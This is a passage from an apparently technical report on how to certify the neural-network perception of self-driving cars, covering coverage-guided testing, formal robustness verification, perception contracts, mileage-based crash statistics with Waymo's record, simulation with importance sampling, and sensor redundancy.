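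This compares detectors better than recall does, but the multipliers are a matter of judgement, and nobody can convert a score of 0.8 into crashes per mile. Salay and colleagues instead count only errors in dangerous situations, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres during a left turn in the rain. The resulting rate can be used directly in the crash budget, which makes it more useful to a certifier. But measuring it takes a lot of testing, because 20 scenarios and ten sets of conditions require 200 separate test samples.

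### Generating tests and counting neurons

Testing on random encounters is a good way to measure a miss rate but a slow way to find faults. At two misses per million encounters, testers would go through half a million, on average, to find each miss. Creating difficult inputs is faster, but testers then need to know the correct output for images that nobody has labelled, and when to stop testing.

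*DeepXplore* (2017) avoids labelling by running several networks trained for the same task and looking for inputs on which they disagree, since at least one of them must then be wrong. As *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it, the search tries to increase both the number of disagreements and the neuron coverage, while keeping to limits that the user sets on how the input may change. Neuron coverage is a counterpart to measuring how much of a program's code the tests run:

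$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons activated by at least one test input}}{\text{all neurons in the network}}$$

A neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds a chosen threshold.

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to driving in a tool called DeepTest. They tested three of the best networks from a public competition to predict steering angles from camera images. The tool altered recorded images in nine ways, including rotation, blur, fog, rain and changes in brightness, and kept combinations that activated more neurons. On average, this doubled the coverage from the original images. To detect errors without labels, they assumed that a car should steer in much the same way when only the lighting or weather changes, and they found thousands of cases in which the networks did not.

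Those cases are good evidence that the networks had faults the recorded images did not reveal. They don't show how often the networks would fail on the road, because the tool selected the images and could produce many variants of one scene.

Neuron coverage is much weaker evidence. According to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), earlier experiments reached nearly 100 percent coverage with 25 random inputs, and testers can still find faults after that. *DeepXplore* reported coverage of only 57.7 to 83.6 percent for three networks after 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Coverage depends so heavily on the network, the inputs and the activation threshold that a rule such as "at least 90 percent" would be trivial for one network to meet and nearly impossible for another.

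Researchers have tried finer measures of coverage. One, defined in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), splits the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts tests that push neurons outside that range. But *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that higher coverage is not a reliable sign of a more robust network.

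Code coverage is useful because only a test that runs a faulty line can expose the fault. The analogy with neurons fails because a network's failure to detect a pedestrian usually results from thousands of them acting together, and activating each one once tests very few of the combinations. Coverage can still help a search program vary its inputs. A certifier should ask to see the failures that the search found and what the developers did about them, but shouldn't use a coverage percentage as an acceptance criterion or add the generated images to the random sample.

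### Proving robustness around one image

Formal verification can cover every input in a region at once. The usual property concerns one image $x$ that the network classifies correctly as class $c$. A proof establishes that

$$f_c(x') > f_j(x') \quad \text{for every other class } j \text{ and every } x' \text{ with } |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i$$

where $f_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ and $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted change to any colour value. On a scale from 0 to 1, a value of 1/255 for $\varepsilon$ lets each one rise or fall by one of its 256 levels. A tiny image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so the region contains up to $3^{3{,}072}$, or about $10^{1{,}466}$, images. No test could try them all, but a single proof covers them.

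For example, suppose a solver has to prove that a small network's output $y$ is always positive. The network has a single input $x$ between −1 and 1. One neuron receives $x$ and another receives $-x$, and each outputs the number it receives if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network's final output is $y = 1.5 - h_1 - h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs of the two neurons.

The simplest approach works out the range of each neuron separately. Both neurons can reach 1, which gives a lower bound of −0.5 for $y$, so the proof fails. But they can't both be 1 at the same time, and the solver can rule that case out by splitting the problem at $x = 0$. On each side one neuron outputs zero, so $y$ is at least 0.5. This method, called branch and bound, always settles problems of this kind eventually, but each split can double the number of cases, and 50 splits could produce $10^{15}$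 of them.

A better first step is to limit each neuron's output with a straight line instead of a single number:

$$h_1 \le \frac{1+x}{2}, \qquad h_2 \le \frac{1-x}{2}$$

When the solver adds these, $x$ cancels out and the sum is at most 1, so the solver has proved without any splitting that $y$ is at least 0.5. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the best current tools calculate such linear bounds layer by layer on graphics processors and split only the cases that remain unsettled.

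The winning tool in that competition settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network, which classifies photographs of everyday objects, had 138 million weights. Its problems ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Solvers can therefore at least attempt networks as large as many that process camera images, although a problem is far easier when only one pixel can change than when the whole image can.

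Verification of object detection is further behind. For the competition's detection problem, researchers replaced the main part of a well-known detector with a much smaller network and fed it images of 52 by 52 pixels. A one-megapixel camera image has about 370 times as many pixels. The solver had to prove that at least one bounding box would still identify the object after small changes to the image.

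Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained specifically to make proofs possible. The results for the standard-width networks, with up to 1,000 seconds for each image, were:

| Test images | Largest change | Correct (%) | Correct and proved robust (%) | Unsettled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes | 2/255 | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
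| Ten classes | 8/255 | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| 200 classes | 1/255 | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 |

Jordan's networks, trained on the same ten classes without this aim, averaged 94.4 percent accuracy. A pedestrian detector that lost that much accuracy to make proofs possible would make the car more dangerous.

Solvers also contain bugs. One tool in the 2026 competition gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. An AI coding assistant largely built the second-placed tool, directed by two researchers over two months. A certifier could trust solvers' results more if the solvers produced proofs that a separate, simpler program could check. The organisers name such proofs as a long-term goal.

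### Why no formula defines a pedestrian

A robustness proof starts from an image already labelled by a human and applies only to images almost identical to it. If the network misses a pedestrian in the original, a proof that its output never changes would show only that it also misses her in every slightly altered copy. The proof also doesn't cover an image of the same pedestrian taken a second later. One competition problem covers changes in a camera's position, which seems more relevant to driving, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

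To prove that a network detects every pedestrian, an engineer would have to give the solver a formula that specifies exactly which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. Nobody can write that formula, and if someone could, the car could use it instead of the network.

Verification works better when the inputs have a physical meaning. A long-standing set of verification problems uses 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Their five inputs describe the aircraft's situation, so engineers can write requirements that cover whole ranges of situations. The motorway networks that Cheng and colleagues verified had the same advantage, because their 84 inputs described vehicles and the road.

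For images, researchers sometimes use a second network in place of the missing formula. In another of the competition's problems, a network generates a camera image from a chosen distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The solver checks that the distance estimated from this image stays close to the chosen one. A successful proof covers a continuous range of distances and surroundings rather than a single photograph. However, it covers only images the generator can produce, which are at most 64 by 64 pixels in this case, and only tests on real recordings can show how closely those images match the road.

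### Perception contracts

A perception contract avoids defining a pedestrian in pixels and instead limits how far the perception output may depart from the truth. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a function $M$ that gives the set of acceptable outputs for each true state $x$ of the car and its surroundings. It has to meet two conditions within a set $R$ of safe states:

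- **Conformance:** in every state in $R$ and every environment the contract covers, the perception system's output lies in $M(x)$.
- **Correctness:** if the car starts in $R$ and the controller receives any output in $M(x)$, the car stays in $R$.

Suppose a car needs 30 metres to stop behind a stationary vehicle and starts braking when its perception system reports a gap of 40 metres or less. The contract could allow the reported gap to exceed the true one by up to 10 metres. When the true gap is 30 metres, the reported gap is then at most 40, so the car is already braking. This proof of correctness doesn't involve images, and engineers can carry it out for a real controller with established methods. For pedestrians, a contract might require the object list to include everyone within a certain distance, with positions accurate to 50 centimetres, a figure Salay and colleagues quote from an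 earlier study.

Conformance still depends on real images, so nobody can prove it for all of them. Researchers check it on recorded or simulated data, and the $3/n$ formula applies again, with contract violations counted instead of misses. The contract helps because it bases which errors count on what the controller requires, and because it leaves only one unproved claim, which a certifier can test.

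Miao and colleagues used contracts to correct perception errors while the car is driving. They tested their method on 45 simulated scenarios in which a cruise-control system using an existing object detector and lane detector had violated its safety requirement. The method estimates which true states could have produced each perception output and makes the controller respond to the riskiest of them. It prevented the violation in 33 scenarios. They attribute the other 12 violations to data-based estimates that did not fully conform, and no proof covers that conformance. Because the original system had failed in every scenario they selected, the 73 percent success rate doesn't indicate how safe the corrected system would be in ordinary driving.

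### When one network does the driving

All these methods except DeepTest's steering checks assume that the perception system has its own output. An end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into driving commands, may have no miss rate to measure. Without that middle term in the crash budget, the company in the example above would have to show directly that fewer than two encounters in a billion lead to a serious crash. That would take 1.5 billion encounters without a serious crash, instead of 1.5 million without a miss.

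A company can recover part of the difference by counting dangerous behaviour instead of crashes. For example, it could record a failure whenever the car reaches its stopping distance from a pedestrian in its path and has not begun to brake. But this test yields much less evidence per mile than checking an object list, where every pedestrian on the pavement tests the detector. When only behaviour is recorded, a car that correctly drives past a pedestrian looks exactly like a car that never detected him. If only one encounter in a hundred calls for a reaction, the other 99 reveal almost nothing about detection. Hoss and colleagues cite a similar point from a US government testing framework, that testing perception outputs, rather than only the car's path, can show at what range the car detects obstacles and whether it classifies them correctly.

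A network can also behave correctly for the wrong reason. A car that slows down at a crossing may be responding to the painted stripes rather than the person. Testers can check this by removing the person from a recording and running the network again. If it brakes just as hard for the empty crossing, its earlier braking was not evidence that it would stop for someone crossing elsewhere. After such tests on recordings, testers also need to test the network in actual driving, as Lambertenghi and colleagues' road tests showed.

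The idea behind contracts still works if engineers apply it to commands. For each true state, they can calculate which steering and braking commands keep the car within the safe set, then test how often the network issues any other command. Formal verification can show that a small change to one image changes the steering angle by no more than a chosen amount, but this doesn't show that the original angle was right.

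Developers can also train the network to output a list of detected objects alongside its driving commands. The assessor can check this list for missed objects, but the commands may not depend on it. The network could list a pedestrian correctly and the car could still drive towards her. A low miss rate on the list can therefore replace tests of the car's behaviour only if the developer shows that the list and the behaviour are linked.

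## Road miles and simulation as statistical evidence

A certifier can also measure how often the whole car crashes, without examining the network's outputs. The crash rate includes the effects of gaps in the training data, the order of the examples and the planner's mistakes, so nobody has to explain how the network learned. This method works equally well for a car driven by a single end-to-end network. But serious crashes are rare even when people drive, so it takes an enormous amount of driving to show that a car has fewer of them.

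### The 275-million-mile calculation

In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, worked out how much driving this would take. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the 32,719 people who died on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The zero-failure test for detectors works for deaths too, with miles in place of encounters. To show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher than this, the number of miles it must drive without a death is

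$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times 10^{-8})} \approx 275{,}000{,}000$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing a car. Kalra (2016) noted in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks, but the company would then have to put a large fleet on the road before it had the evidence to justify doing so. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies as an intermediate step, with regulations that change as evidence comes in.

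The same arithmetic is much kinder to claims about injuries and crashes, which are far more common than deaths:

| What the company wants to show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
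| A rate 20 percent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The journal version, *Driving to safety*, discloses that Kalra's spouse was a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project, which later became Waymo. It states that neither the spouse nor Google influenced the work. Readers can check the calculation regardless of this connection.

### Why a small improvement takes billions of miles

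Showing that a car is slightly safer than human drivers takes so long because the difference has to be larger than chance would easily produce. Suppose the car's true death rate is 20 percent below the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, we would expect about 54 deaths with human drivers and 43 with the car. The gap is 11 deaths, but the car's total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{43}$, or 6.6. For 95 percent confidence, the gap must be at least 1.645 standard deviations, which is also about 11 deaths. A car that is 20 percent safer would therefore pass a 5-billion-mile test only about half the time.

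To give it an 80 percent chance of passing, Kalra and Paddock use

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{H-\lambda}\right)^2$$

where $H$ is the human death rate and $\lambda$ the car's. This gives 11 billion miles for a 20 percent improvement. For a 5 percent improvement it gives 215 billion, because the gap in the denominator is a quarter as large and the formula squares it.

A big improvement is much easier to demonstrate. If a car drove about 580 million miles with no more than two deaths, we could be 95 percent confident that it was safer than human drivers. A car with a death rate 80 percent below the human rate would have an 87 percent chance of passing this test.

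The human fatality rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because vehicles improved, but all these figures are calculated as if it were fixed and exactly known. A car 20 percent safer than human drivers in 1994 would have been more dangerous than human drivers in 2013.

### The same problem in aircraft software

More than twenty years before the RAND report, Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA for life-critical software. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testing a single copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years.

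Cars have an easier reliability target than aircraft systems. At 25 miles per hour, human drivers have about one death per 3.7 million hours, nearly 3,000 times the failure rate in Butler and Finelli's example. Robotaxi companies also test thousands of identical copies at once, which makers of aircraft systems can rarely afford. But the problem of testing aircraft systems applies more to cars as they get safer. A car with 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers would fall within Butler and Finelli's ultra-reliable range, which is less than one failure in 10 million hours.

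Butler and Finelli also considered the shortcut of fixing each fault that testing reveals, plotting how fast the failure rate falls and extending the line. In one program they examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. By their extrapolation, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aircraft target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

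Developers of self-driving cars have a similar curve for disengagements, when control passes from the software to a human driver. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accept extrapolating the trend for planning but reject it as a basis for safety decisions. A company could halve its disengagements by fixing awkward stops at junctions without making its cars any less likely to miss a pedestrian.

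### Adding evidence from before the road test

The RAND calculation leaves out what engineers knew about the car before it started driving. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. An assessor states in advance how likely each possible death rate is, then updates those probabilities as the miles accumulate. But nobody can justify a complete set of starting probabilities for a new car, and when there are few or no deaths, an arbitrary choice of those probabilities can determine the answer.

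Zhao and colleagues' method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for much less. The assessor states a probability $\theta$ that the car meets an ambitious engineering goal, a death rate of at most $\varepsilon$. The method then considers every set of probabilities consistent with that statement and uses whichever gives the least confidence in the car. If nobody dies in $n$ miles, the worst case puts all the remaining probability on a death rate just above $p$, the limit the company wants to demonstrate, because such a car is the hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. The odds that the car meets the limit are then approximately

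$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\; e^{\,n(p-\varepsilon)}$$

In one of their examples, the limit is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the goal is a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90 percent confident that the car meets the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. To reach 95 percent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, the odds must increase by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. For an assessor who starts with 10 percent confidence, the odds must increase by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles without a death, much more than the RAND figure.

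The 69 million miles are a comparatively low requirement, but they only raise confidence from 90 to 95 percent. Most of that confidence comes from the prior belief that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that engineers could support this belief by using established methods to verify relatively simple safety systems that monitor the learned software. Tests of a perception network alone could hardly justify that belief.

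After a single death, the method needs nearly 1.6 billion miles for the same limit and the same 90 percent starting confidence, whereas the classical method needs about 435 million. The requirement is so high because the example assumes that a good car may be almost perfect, with one death in $10^{15}$ miles. A death would be extremely unlikely for such a car, so it counts heavily against the car being good. If the assessor instead assumed that a good car has exactly the goal's death rate, the requirement would be about 500 million miles. A certifier should therefore ask for the calculation under several assumptions about the lowest death rate a good car could have.

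The method can also estimate how well evidence transfers to a new city or release. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city. The car needs about 19 million more miles in a second city if the assessor is 99 percent sure that it will be no more dangerous there, but about 170 million, more than the first city required, if the assessor is only 80 percent sure.

### What the fleet record shows

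When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's safety data page. This is almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction (%) | 95 percent interval (%) |
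|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 | 79 to 85 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 | 77 to 85 |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo | 13 | 288 | 95 | 92 to 98 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 | 85 to 99 |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93 | 84 to 97 |

The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals here are calculated from those counts and treat crashes as independent and the human rate as exact, so they include only the uncertainty from chance. They would be too narrow if one faulty release caused a cluster of crashes across the fleet.

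The pedestrian figures are the most relevant to learned perception. A network that often failed to detect people in the car's path would almost certainly have injured more than seven pedestrians in 271 million miles. The total is weaker evidence about rare conditions. If wheelchair users at night account for one pedestrian encounter in 100,000, the network could handle those encounters badly without noticeably changing the total.

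Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed papers, but the figures to June 2026 are newer than any of them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of these papers. One found an 80 percent lower rate of injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, close to the latest figure. The other covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The latest data show the same pattern, with 15 such injury crashes against an expected 404 for human drivers. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against an expected 169.

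### Which human drivers to compare with

The human crash rate depends heavily on where people drive. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 for Phoenix. Waymo also weights the areas within each city by how much its cars drive in them, since busy districts have more crashes. It cannot adjust for the time of day because the available mileage data are annual averages.

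Waymo also raises the human crash rate to account for unreported crashes, using a government estimate that 32 percent of human injury crashes never reach the police. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. The comparisons for serious injuries and airbag deployments do not use the correction.

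Crash rates also depend on whether researchers count crashes or crashed vehicles. Police recorded 5.9 million US crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's record counts every Waymo vehicle involved in a crash, so it has to be compared with the rate for crashed vehicles. Comparing it with the rate for crashes would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

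A more basic objection is that the average includes drunk, distracted and tired drivers, and a certifier might reasonably expect a machine to match a sober, attentive one. Waymo replies that no mileage data exist for such drivers, and that the overall average is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on current road safety. The objection is fair, but impaired and inattentive drivers can't account for all of the difference. According to figures that Kalra and Paddock cite, alcohol, distraction and fatigue are involved in at most 53.5 percent of fatal crashes. If the same applied to serious-injury crashes, removing all of them would leave about 27 expected crashes, against Waymo's three.

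Newer cars crash less than older ones, but this explains very little of Waymo's lower rate of injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, covering insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 percent lower than for all human-driven cars and 90 percent lower than for recent models with driver assistance.

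Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, so part of the reduction in injuries could come from having fewer people on board. But airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag deployments is just as large.

### Independent checks and criticism

Waymo both operates the cars and produces these comparisons, so independent analysis is particularly valuable. The most thorough is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. The researchers made the crashes comparable in a different way. Federal rules required companies to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22 percent of them to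 the police.

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so only Waymo's rate could be calculated. Its cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. With 64 crashes, the 95 percent interval for the 68 percent reduction is roughly 60 to 76 percent. This interval accounts for chance but not for errors of judgement in reading the descriptions.

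IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city, with 76 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own comparison shows 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different outcomes, but they probably also differ because IIHS used the average for the whole urban area as its benchmark, whereas Waymo gave more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most.

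The IIHS study is an independent analysis of data from Waymo, which supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions. The law requires Waymo to report crashes, and NHTSA can investigate if it suspects gaps. IIHS considers the federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a much larger fleet, mainly because companies don't have to report mileage and researchers can't keep reading every crash description themselves.

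A crash rate also does not show who caused the crashes. The Understanding AI article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examines Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and other road users hit a Waymo in some other way in another 24. Only one crash involved a moving Waymo hitting someone in circumstances where it might plausibly share the blame. It struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 miles per hour.

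Most of Waymo's apparent mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. Some of these may be perception errors. In one case, a car stopped because it detected a possible emergency vehicle, which may not have existed, and another vehicle hit it from behind. A certifier therefore shouldn't discard a crash just because the other driver was legally at fault.

Waymo's comparison can also leave out crashes that its cars cause without being hit. In October 2025 a Waymo stopped in a lane of a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. A driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo excludes crashes in which its car isn't touched, and points out that police data do not count untouched vehicles either. This makes the comparison consistent, but cars that often stop in dangerous places could cause crashes that the comparison never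 counts.

The comparison also covers only part of what a company might want to certify. It excludes freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. The record is strong evidence about an average mile on surface streets in the five cities, but not about snow or rural highways. It also combines many software releases, so it does not establish the crash rate of any one of them.

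### Whether deaths can be compared

Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it doesn't have enough miles for a statistically reliable one. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. If no deaths had occurred, Waymo would have come very close to the 95 percent confidence in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them and drove off, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). Statistics for human drivers include deaths of this kind, so leaving this one out would bias the comparison, even though few people would blame the Waymo. With one death, the classical calculation requires about 435 million miles. Waymo's fleet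 drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace its total would pass 435 million in 2027.

The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for robotaxis. It includes freeways and rural roads, where people drive much faster than on the city streets in Waymo's comparison, and it counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. A fair comparison needs a local rate for fatal crashes on surface streets. If that rate is lower than the national one, the comparison will require more miles of driving.

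Until then, serious injury or death is the best substitute, although the result depends on only three crashes. That number may rise, because Waymo marks a case as unknown until it has the police report. Newer crashes could also change it quickly. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* reports that in July 2026 a driver in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, then crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. The pedestrian was seriously injured, so the crash might count even though the Waymo had nothing to do with that injury. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis* describes a crash in November, when a speeding car hit a Waymo stopped at an intersection in Phoenix and left one person with life-threatening injuries. But even six serious crashes in 271 million miles, twice the current figure, would be 90 percent below the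 human rate.

### Replaying and generating traffic

Road miles accumulate slowly and mostly after release, so developers do much of their testing in simulation. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Ten billion miles on real roads would nearly have been enough to show a 20 percent reduction in deaths. Simulated miles are evidence only to the extent that the simulator reproduces what would happen on the road.

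The simplest kind of simulation replays a recorded drive with new software in control. It uses real sensor data and real traffic, but works only while the new software does roughly what the old software did. If the new software brakes a second earlier, the recorded camera images no longer match the car's position, and the recorded car behind doesn't react and may drive through the simulated one. Developers can give other road users simple rules for reacting, but then the behaviour of the traffic is partly invented.

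Waymo simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is some evidence about deaths, which the road record can't yet provide. But because the study started from crashes that people had, it could not reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

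Developers can also generate traffic from scratch, using models of how people drive. *TeraSim* (2025) used this approach to test the planner of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. In about 6,000 simulated drives, the planner crashed about once every 240 miles, some 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The test did not cover perception, because the simulator gave the planner the true positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights. Confirming the simulated crash rate would require comparing it with Autoware's crash rate on real roads.

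### Making dangerous events more common

Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones. Engineers can save time by making dangerous events far more common than they really are, then correcting for this in the result. Statisticians call the method importance sampling. If $P(x)$ is the probability of a situation $x$ in real traffic and $Q(x)$ its probability in the simulator, the estimated crash rate over $N$ simulated drives is

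$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if drive $i$ ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once in a million miles, and one in ten of these cut-ins leads to a crash. The true rate is then 0.1 crashes per million miles. If the simulator stages a dangerous cut-in every 100 miles, a million simulated miles contain 10,000 cut-ins and about 1,000 crashes. Cut-ins are 10,000 times more common in the simulator than on the road, so each crash is counted as 1/10,000 of a crash. This gives the true rate of 0.1 crashes per million miles, with a sampling error of about 3 percent. Simulating cut-ins at their true rate would take 10 billion miles to produce 1,000 crashes.

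Choosing which events to stage is harder in real traffic, where danger can develop over several seconds and involve several vehicles. Feng and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that they had trained software to create such situations by controlling the surrounding vehicles, and that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The method removes the need for billions of simulated miles, but it still requires knowing how often dangerous events happen in real traffic. If people cut in ten times as often as the company assumes, the true crash rate from cut-ins is ten times the estimate. An event that the simulator never stages adds nothing to the estimate, however common it is on the road. If the simulator makes a type of crash 100 times less common than in real traffic, each one is weighted as 100 crashes, and most tests will contain none. The estimate may look precise until one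 such crash happens and it jumps. A certifier should check how much the largest weights contribute to the total.

### Checking the simulator

Engineers validate a simulator by comparing its results with reality. They can run the same pedestrian encounter on a test track and in simulation, then compare when the car detects the pedestrian, when it brakes and where it stops. They can also check whether simulated traffic has realistic speeds, distances between vehicles and near misses. They should not validate the simulator with the real data used to build it, for the same reason that developers keep training and test images apart.

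A simulation can closely match track tests and still predict the wrong safety outcome. At 45 miles per hour, a car needs about 48 metres to stop on dry asphalt. If the perception system detects a pedestrian at 52 metres in simulation but at 46 on the track, the simulated car stops in time and the real one doesn't. Validation should therefore compare safety outcomes as well as average detection distances.

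Validating a simulator takes even more data when the perception system is learned. Suppose engineers reproduce 300 real encounters in simulation, and the network detects the pedestrian in both the real and simulated versions every time. By the $3/n$ formula, they can be 95 percent confident that the network's results differ between the two versions in less than 1 percent of such encounters. But the example company in the section on testing needs a miss rate below two per million, and an undetected difference of 1 percent could hide a miss rate 5,000 times that limit. The company would need to match 1.5 million real encounters to rule this out, which would be enough to test the network without the simulator.

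Simulation error is less of a problem for braking and steering, because the physics of tyres and brakes changes smoothly and is well understood. A small error in simulated friction usually causes a small error in stopping distance, but a small error in a simulated image can cause a large change in a neural network's output. A rendered pedestrian can look perfect to a person but lack the sensor noise, reflections or blur that affect the network on the road. The network may detect the rendered pedestrian more or less easily than a real one, and nobody can tell which from the picture. If the developers also trained the network on images from the same simulator, it may have learned to recognise the way the simulator draws people.

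Companies can avoid some of this by measuring the network's miss rate on real recordings and using simulation only to estimate how often a miss leads to a crash. The misses they insert into the simulation have to last as long as real ones, or the car will look much safer than it is.

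## Redundancy, monitors and restricted operating conditions

A perception network that just meets the example limit of two misses per million encounters will still miss some pedestrians, so engineers also try to prevent a miss from causing a crash. They can give the car a second way to detect pedestrians, add software that checks the network during the drive, or keep the car out of conditions where the network often fails.

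### Independent sensors and networks

A car can run one detector on its camera images, another on its lidar points and a third on its radar signals, and brake if any of them detects someone ahead. Each sensor and its detector form a channel. If two channels each miss one object in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same object about once in a million objects.

Independence would also make testing much shorter. To keep joint misses below two per million, each channel would need a miss rate of only about one in 700. Each could demonstrate this in about 2,600 encounters without a miss, whereas a single channel needs 1.5 million. (The 3 in the $3/n$ formula becomes 3.7 here, because the company is making two claims and needs more confidence in each.)

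Real channels often fail for the same reason. A parked van hides a child from both the camera and the lidar, and fog scatters both visible light and laser pulses. Suppose each channel misses 1,000 out of a million objects, and 5 percent of those misses have a cause that also makes the other channel miss. Both channels then miss the same 50 objects through shared causes and about one more by coincidence, for a total of about 51, compared with about one if their failures were independent.

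Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general formula for two channels with the same small miss rate $p$:

$$P(\text{both miss}) \approx \rho p + p^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two channels' misses. Applied to the limit of two joint misses per million, the formula gives these requirements:

| Correlation | Highest miss rate for each channel | Encounters each must handle without a miss |
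|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 700 | 2,600 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,100 | 19,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 25,000 | 92,000 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 125,000 | 460,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 300,000 | 1.1 million |

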